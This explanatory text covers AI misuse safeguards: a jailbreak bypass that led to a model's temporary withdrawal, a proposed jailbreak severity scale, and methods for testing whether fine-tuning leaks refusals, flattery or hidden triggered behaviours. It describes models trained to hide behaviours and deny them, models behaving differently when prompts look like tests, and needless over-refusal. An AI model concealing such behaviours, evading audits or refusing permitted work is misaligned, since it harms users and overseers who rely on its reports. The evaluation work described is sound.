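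The comparison with other models is good evidence that the reported outputs did little to help attackers, but weaker evidence about what the technique could unlock. A bypass that unlocked an easy task in one report might later unlock a much harder one, and repeating the easy task on other models wouldn't reveal this. To settle the question, someone would have to try the same technique on tasks that only Fable 5 could do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest models, but it doesn't describe how widely it tested this.

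Anthropic then trained a new classifier to target the reported behavior. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the remaining cases may yield some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a new one or a version of this one adapted to evade it.

The new classifier raised more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more in its announcement. If Anthropic's account of the bypass is right, programmers got these false alarms in exchange for blocking something that was barely dangerous. The classifier's main benefit may have been helping to get the models back online.

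The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes this verdict to Anthropic.

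If the government's own testers did think the original safeguards were that strong, taking the model offline over this bypass is harder to justify. But officials had to act before anyone had finished checking the report, and they had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be to warrant action. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the decision to lift the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's record showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

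### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on scores for four axes:

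| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Many retries and great skill with language models | It works on the first or second try |
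| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of expertise, the first in cybersecurity and the second in using language models. A jailbreak's output could therefore be valuable even to professional hackers, while the jailbreak itself is too difficult for most of them to use.

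A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick fix, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with others.

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it just before then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

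The June bypass would also be CJS-0 on Anthropic's account, since other models could produce the same results. The scale would have given officials a reason to wait only if they accepted that account. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and its rule about capability gain matches the argument the company had just made. The rule is still sensible if someone other than the developer can check how much capability a jailbreak adds.

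Adding the scores can also give the same total to jailbreaks that aren't equally dangerous. A jailbreak that scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each other axis totals 7, as does one that scores 4 for capability gain and 1 on each other axis. The second gives an attacker far more dangerous help. Assessors can correct this by raising the second jailbreak's level, but they can't lower the level of the first.

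Anthropic planned to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to each jailbreak. For the most severe, such as one that attackers are already using against a power grid, it would start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also opened a program for researchers to report jailbreaks and said it was setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks, modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use for software flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes.

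### Pausing releases until the filters improve

With Fable 5, Anthropic responded to doubts about its classifiers by widening the safety margin and releasing the model. By November 30, 2026, it had instead paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, as chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei argues in the essay that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them.

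The essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model. According to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no security incident had prompted it. The release pause is a separate decision that depends on the quality of the classifiers rather than on a date.

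The pause doesn't necessarily contradict June's favorable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards, because a successful jailbreak of a more capable model does more damage. If each success did ten times as much harm and attackers tried equally often, the success rate would have to fall to a tenth of its previous level to keep the total risk the same.

Anthropic hasn't published the standard its classifiers have to meet, and a demanding one would be hard to verify by red-teaming alone. If red-teamers find no vulnerability in N independent attempts, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/N. If the standard were a tenth of the newest system's measured rate, or about 0.5 vulnerabilities per million attempts, red-teamers would have to make about 6 million attempts without a success to show that a classifier met it. That is 30 times as many attempts as Cunningham and colleagues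 recorded for that system.

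## How to test that a behavior has not leaked

Red-teaming can show whether attackers get past a gate, but not whether adding the gate changed how the model treats everyone else. A developer has to compare the model with and without the gate, including in contexts where the gate should make no difference.

Suppose a company wants its general-purpose assistant to refuse only questions about how much medicine to take. It fine-tunes the model on 2,000 refusals from a pharmacy's help desk, where every question begins with a ticket number.

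### A grid of four contexts

The company tests the original model and the changed one on the same prompts, 1,000 from each of four contexts:

| Context | Example | What the change should do |
|---|---|---|
| Target | How much ibuprofen can I take for a fever? | Raise refusals sharply |
| Near miss | How much fertilizer do tomatoes need? | Nothing |
| Ordinary | What time zone is Lisbon in? | Nothing |
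| Training cue | Ticket 4471: What time zone is Lisbon in? | Nothing |

Models trained on insecure code or poisoned recipes often behaved well until a prompt resembled their training data, so the last row tests for this. It uses the same questions as the ordinary row and adds only a ticket number, so any difference between the two rows comes from that cue. All the prompts should look like real traffic, since a model may be more careful with prompts that look like tests.

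Suppose the refusal rates are as follows:

| Context | Original model | Changed model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 12.0% | 94.0% | +82.0 |
| Near miss | 11.0% | 12.0% | +1.0 |
| Ordinary | 0.2% | 0.3% | +0.1 |
| Training cue | 0.4% | 9.0% | +8.6 |

The original model already refused 11% of near misses, so nearly all of the changed model's over-triggering on them was there before training. Someone who tested only the changed model would wrongly conclude that near misses were its worst off-target problem. The leakage is in the last row, where a ticket number raises refusals by 8.7 points in the changed model and by 0.2 in the original, so training accounts for about 8.5 points of the cue's effect.

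The company still can't tell whether the refusals caused this or whether any fine-tuning on tickets would have done the same. To find out, it can train another copy of the original model on the same tickets with ordinary, helpful answers. The LessWrong post *inoculation prompting hides misalignment* uses similar controls, comparing models trained on bad medical advice with one trained on correct medical advice and with the untouched original.

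### Counting the prompts that switched

The one-point rise on near misses could mean that 10 prompts switched from an answer to a refusal, or that 60 switched to a refusal and 50 switched the other way, which would be a much larger change in behavior. The company should therefore count switches in each direction. If the models choose their words partly at random, some prompts will switch even between two runs of the original model. Running the original again shows how many do.

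Joad and colleagues' test for refusal directions can detect both lost and new refusals, because the original model refused half of the prompts it should have refused and half of those it should have answered. The pharmacy company should likewise add harmful requests on other subjects to its tests, in case fine-tuning has made the model more willing to answer them.

### What refusal rates miss

A refusal rate measures only whether each reply is a refusal. If the changed model still answers the question about Lisbon but now adds a suggestion to consult a professional, the rate stays the same.

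KL divergence can detect smaller changes, because it compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P is the original model's distribution, Q is the changed model's, and the sum runs over every token x. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

The order of the two models in the KL divergence matters. Suppose the original model P gives a 0.1% chance to a token that opens a refusal, the changed model Q gives it 20%, and the other tokens keep their relative proportions. KL(P ‖ Q) is then 0.22, but KL(Q ‖ P) is 0.88. KL(P ‖ Q) is smaller because it gives little weight to tokens the original model rarely produced, including those that open new refusals.

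Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, discarded any steering setting whose average KL divergence on everyday instructions, measured at the first token of the reply, was above 0.1. An average can hide a severe change on a few prompts. If a model's chance of answering a prompt falls from 99.9% to 1%, the divergence on that prompt is about 4.6. If that happens on 1% of prompts and the divergence is 0.01 on the rest, the average is only about 0.06, which is below the limit.

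A check on the first token also misses changes later in the reply, though a developer can compute the divergence at every token instead. High divergence doesn't prove harm, because a switch from "Sure" to "Certainly" can produce it.

Researchers in model editing usually report three scores, which carry over to the pharmacy model:

| Score | In model editing | For the pharmacy model |
|---|---|---|
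| Efficacy | Share of the edited requests that get the new answer | Share of the training questions that it refuses |
| Generalization | Share of rewordings that get the new answer | Share of new dosage questions that it refuses |
| Locality | Share of unrelated requests whose answer stays the same | Share of off-target prompts on which it makes the same decision as the original |

A high efficacy score could simply mean that the model memorized the training questions. Measured generalization depends on how much the test questions differ from the training questions, so a test that only rewords them will overstate how well the model generalizes.

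Locality depends on which off-target prompts the developer includes. If every switch in the grid was toward refusal, 97 of the 3,000 off-target prompts switched, for a locality of 96.8%. It is only 91.4% on the ticketed questions in the training-cue row, and 99.45% on the other off-target prompts. Locality also counts every change from the original model's behavior as an error, so the score would fall if the new training fixed some of the original's needless refusals.

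### Side effects that capability benchmarks miss

As evidence that training changed nothing else, developers often report steady scores on benchmarks such as MMLU. These benchmarks mostly measure whether a model picks the right answer, so they are good at detecting lost knowledge or incoherence. They contain few prompts that would reveal new flattery, needless warnings or a trigger learned in training. For example, the model trained on poisoned fish recipes in *Conditional misalignment* still matched the original model's score on TruthfulQA.

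SteeringSafety measures this more broadly. Siu and colleagues used five methods to steer three small open models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B). Each steering vector had one goal, either suppressing refusals, reducing hallucinations or reducing bias. They then tested the steered models on 18 datasets covering nine areas of behavior, including the ones they hadn't tried to change.

They call the side effects entanglement, which they measure as a root mean square:

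entanglement = √(average over off-target datasets of (steered score − original score)²)

If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, their average change is zero, but the entanglement is 10. These are some of the results in percentage points, averaged across models and methods:

| Area that changed | When suppressing refusals | When reducing hallucinations | When reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
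| Social behavior | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Social behavior here includes flattery, favoring certain brands, claiming human traits and trying to prolong a conversation. A developer who suppressed refusals and then checked only the reasoning benchmarks would have found a change of less than one point. Every steering setting in the table had also passed the KL filter.

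Some of this could be noise, because squared changes can't cancel out and each social dataset had only about 110 prompts. Random switches would help about as often as they hurt, but when the researchers suppressed refusals, harmful changes made up 99% of the squared change in social behavior. Chance therefore can't explain most of it.

Without the KL filter, entanglement often more than doubled for refusals and hallucinations. Siu and colleagues also tried replacing the filter with a gate based on CAST, which steers only when a prompt meets a condition. For refusals, the gate kept the stronger effect of unfiltered steering and brought entanglement back to about the filtered level. For bias, the gate worked poorly because the bias prompts were too similar to the everyday prompts in the calibration data, so it fired when it shouldn't have. Even with a gate, Llama became partly jailbroken and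 considerably more biased when it was steered to contradict its source text less often.

These figures suggest that the company should test the pharmacy model for side effects on flattery and moral judgment as well as reasoning, but they don't predict what those tests would find. Siu and colleagues removed refusals instead of adding them, because adding a refusal vector tends to make a model refuse everything. They also limited replies to 64 tokens.

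Changing an unrelated trait can also affect refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open models toward traits such as openness or sycophancy. This changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, sometimes by tens of percentage points. In five of the six models, the effect depended strongly on how far the steering vector pointed along or against the model's refusal direction, and removing that component from the vector reduced the effect. A developer should therefore check refusals even after a change that seems unrelated to them.

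### How many prompts are enough

Suppose the changed model refuses none of n ordinary prompts. The 3/n bound used earlier for red-teaming applies here too, and it has a short derivation. If the true refusal rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no refusals is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

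For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about −ln(0.05) / n, or roughly 3/n.

| Prompts with no refusals | The true rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A model that refuses 1 ordinary request in 34 could therefore still answer all 100 test prompts without a refusal. To show that the refusal rate is below 0.05%, the flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on real traffic, the company needs about 6,000 prompts with no refusals. If the model refuses one prompt, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 9,500 prompts.

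The original model may also refuse a few ordinary prompts. If it does, the company can apply the same rule to the prompts that only the changed model refuses.

Asking the same questions repeatedly doesn't test how a model answers other questions. If a model gives 100 good answers to each of the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, its rate of bad answers to those questions is probably below about 0.4%, but its rate on a ninth question could be much higher.

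### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Now suppose the company tests near misses with only 50 prompts for each model. The original refuses 2 and the changed model refuses 5, a rise of 6 percentage points with a 95% interval of roughly −4 to +16. Because the interval includes zero, the company could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the data are compatible with a rise of 16 points. With fewer prompts, the company would be even more likely to find no significant difference.

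Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The developer chooses a margin δ, the largest change that would be acceptable, and then has to reject both of these hypotheses:

- The change is −δ or lower.
- The change is +δ or higher.

If each test has a 5% error rate, rejecting both hypotheses is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ. A small study usually fails this test because its interval is too wide.

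With a margin of 2 points, the one-point rise on near misses could pass or fail, depending on the switches behind it:

| Switches among 1,000 near misses | 90% interval for the change (points) | Within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to refusal, none back | +0.5 to +1.5 | Yes |
| 60 to refusal, 50 back | −0.7 to +2.7 | No |

In the first row, the change is statistically significant but small enough to accept. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a similar result for two audio systems. The interval for the difference in their ratings ran from +0.002 to +0.229 on a five-point scale, which is entirely above zero but within the margin of 0.25.

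The margin determines what the test can prove, so the developer should fix it before seeing the results. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which tests whether fine-tuning reduced a model's accuracy, used a margin of 5 points, fixed before the main experiment. The paper acknowledges that this margin was a judgment call and not based on an external standard. Five points may be reasonable for accuracy on a difficult task, but it would be far too loose for refusals of ordinary questions, because a model that newly refused 1 in 25 of them could pass.

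*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses equivalence testing to check whether inoculation prompting works as well on models that had alignment pretraining, in which the original training text is selected to give a model better values. The researchers compared two such models with an ordinary model of the same size, 6.9 billion weights. Strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% across all three. At each of three prompt strengths, the effect on the alignment-pretrained models was within 3 percentage points of the effect on the ordinary one.

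This is much better evidence than a nonsignificant difference would have been, but a 3-point margin is wide here. The whole benefit of strong inoculation was only about 7 points, so a model that lost a third of it could still have passed. The separate intervals are more reassuring because they put the misalignment remaining after strong inoculation between 0.1% and 0.7% in every model.

### Errors in the judge

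All these calculations assume that every reply is labeled correctly. With thousands of replies, a language model usually does the labeling, and it makes mistakes.

In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), people reviewed 500 replies that a small judge model had labeled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) used two judges and kept the labels on which they agreed. Those labels matched a human's on 81 of 89 replies, in a sample weighted toward difficult cases. Seven of the 8 errors were replies that the judges labeled as refusals and the human labeled as answers.

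Partial refusals are especially hard to label. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 97% agreement on labels for refusals and 79% for compliant replies, but only 49% for partial refusals. Overall agreement was still 96% because most of the replies were plain refusals. The pharmacy model's replies to ordinary questions would have a very different mix, so the 96% figure may not apply to them.

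A judge's sensitivity is the share of real refusals it labels as refusals, and its specificity is the share of other replies it labels correctly. If a developer knows both, it can correct a measured rate with a formula given in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 98%, the 9% refusal rate on ticketed questions becomes (0.09 − 0.02) / 0.95, or about 7.4%.

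The correction is much less useful for rare refusals. The same judge would measure a refusal rate of about 2% for a model that never refused anything, which is 40 times the 0.05% that the company wants to rule out. On 6,000 ordinary prompts, it would wrongly label about 120 responses as refusals. That is few enough for someone to read them all and remove this kind of error.

Reading the flagged replies doesn't reveal the refusals that the judge missed. If the judge's sensitivity is 80%, the bound after a clean test is 3 / (0.8 × n), and the company needs 7,500 prompts instead of 6,000. With a sensitivity of 20%, it would need 30,000. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied a judge with roughly that sensitivity, points out that when a judge reports a rate of 0%, nobody can bound the true rate without human labels.

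Using the same judge for both models helps because constant errors partly cancel. With the sensitivity and specificity above, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 9.5. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that reusing one correction across models assumes the judge makes the same errors on each. Fine-tuning could easily break that assumption. If the pharmacy model starts adding cautious remarks to its answers, the judge may label some of them as refusals, and the company would mistake a change in tone for a change in what the model will answer. People should therefore check a sample of labels from both models in every context. The paper also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

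### Searching for triggers nobody listed

The training-cue row can contain only cues the company thought of. It included ticket numbers, but the model might instead have learned to refuse whenever a user mentions a child, because many of the help desk's questions came from parents.

If the company has a long list of candidate prompts, it can first test those whose activations are most similar to those of the training context. Kwon and colleagues found that similarity in activations predicts triggers better than similarity in wording. Automated audits can search for triggers without a list.

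In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well such audits work. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

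The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs with ordinary chat alone. Its success rate rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or altered the target's activations helped less, and one that steered the target toward honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%. The agent overlooked or misread useful evidence from some tools.

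An audit that finds nothing is therefore only mildly reassuring. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a hidden side effect. If an audit would find it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 10%. Repeating the audit may not help much, because success depended heavily on which behavior was hidden. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64.

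A developer auditing its own change has an advantage over Sheshadri and colleagues' agent because it has the original model and the training data as well as the changed model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives its agents all three and asks them to rate the risk from 0 to 10. Its test set had eight malicious fine-tunes and five harmless ones, which is too few harmless ones to establish a false-alarm rate. Even zero false alarms in five would be compatible with a rate of up to 45%.

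*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes an alternative to searching through prompts. The auditor fine-tunes a limited set of the model's parameters on a small, fixed collection of examples, which can reveal a hidden behavior even if the auditor doesn't know its trigger. The method worked in controlled settings, but nobody has yet compared it thoroughly with other kinds of audit.

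### Scoring live traffic without acting on it

Real users send prompts that no tester would write. A shadow deployment, like the one Cunningham and colleagues used to measure their flag rate, tests a system on those prompts without changing what users see. The pharmacy company has no separate gate to test this way, but it can send live prompts to both models, show users only the original model's replies, and compare the two models' decisions.

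*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an error found on the first day of a monitor's shadow deployment. The monitor checked an AI agent's output for signs of fabricated content, such as repeated boilerplate. It flagged a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources all used, a false alarm that would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days.

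By the 3/n rule, 26 days without an alert show only that the monitor would fire on fewer than about 11% of days. A broken monitor would also be silent. Anthropic's classifiers raised no flags on its contractor platforms for eleven months because they weren't running there. After fixing the agent monitor, its developers reran a set of known cases, and it still caught all six faults and passed all four harmless examples. Sending a few such cases through the live system would also confirm that traffic is reaching the gate.

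A shadow deployment measures how often a gate fires but not how often it fires correctly, so people still have to review the flagged requests. Finding the harmful requests the gate allowed is far more work. For the gate in the earlier example, with a false omission rate of about 1 in 200,000, reviewers would read about 200,000 allowed requests on average for each harmful one they found.

Shadow deployment also can't show how people respond to the new behavior. If the pharmacy model refuses a question in shadow, the user sees the original's answer and continues from there, so the company doesn't learn whether a refused user would have rephrased the question, given up or called a pharmacist. A canary deployment, which *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes as a possible next step, gives the new model a small share of real traffic and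 increases it if early results are good. Any remaining wrong refusals then reach some users, so the company should start with a share small enough that it can review those refusals and reverse the change quickly.
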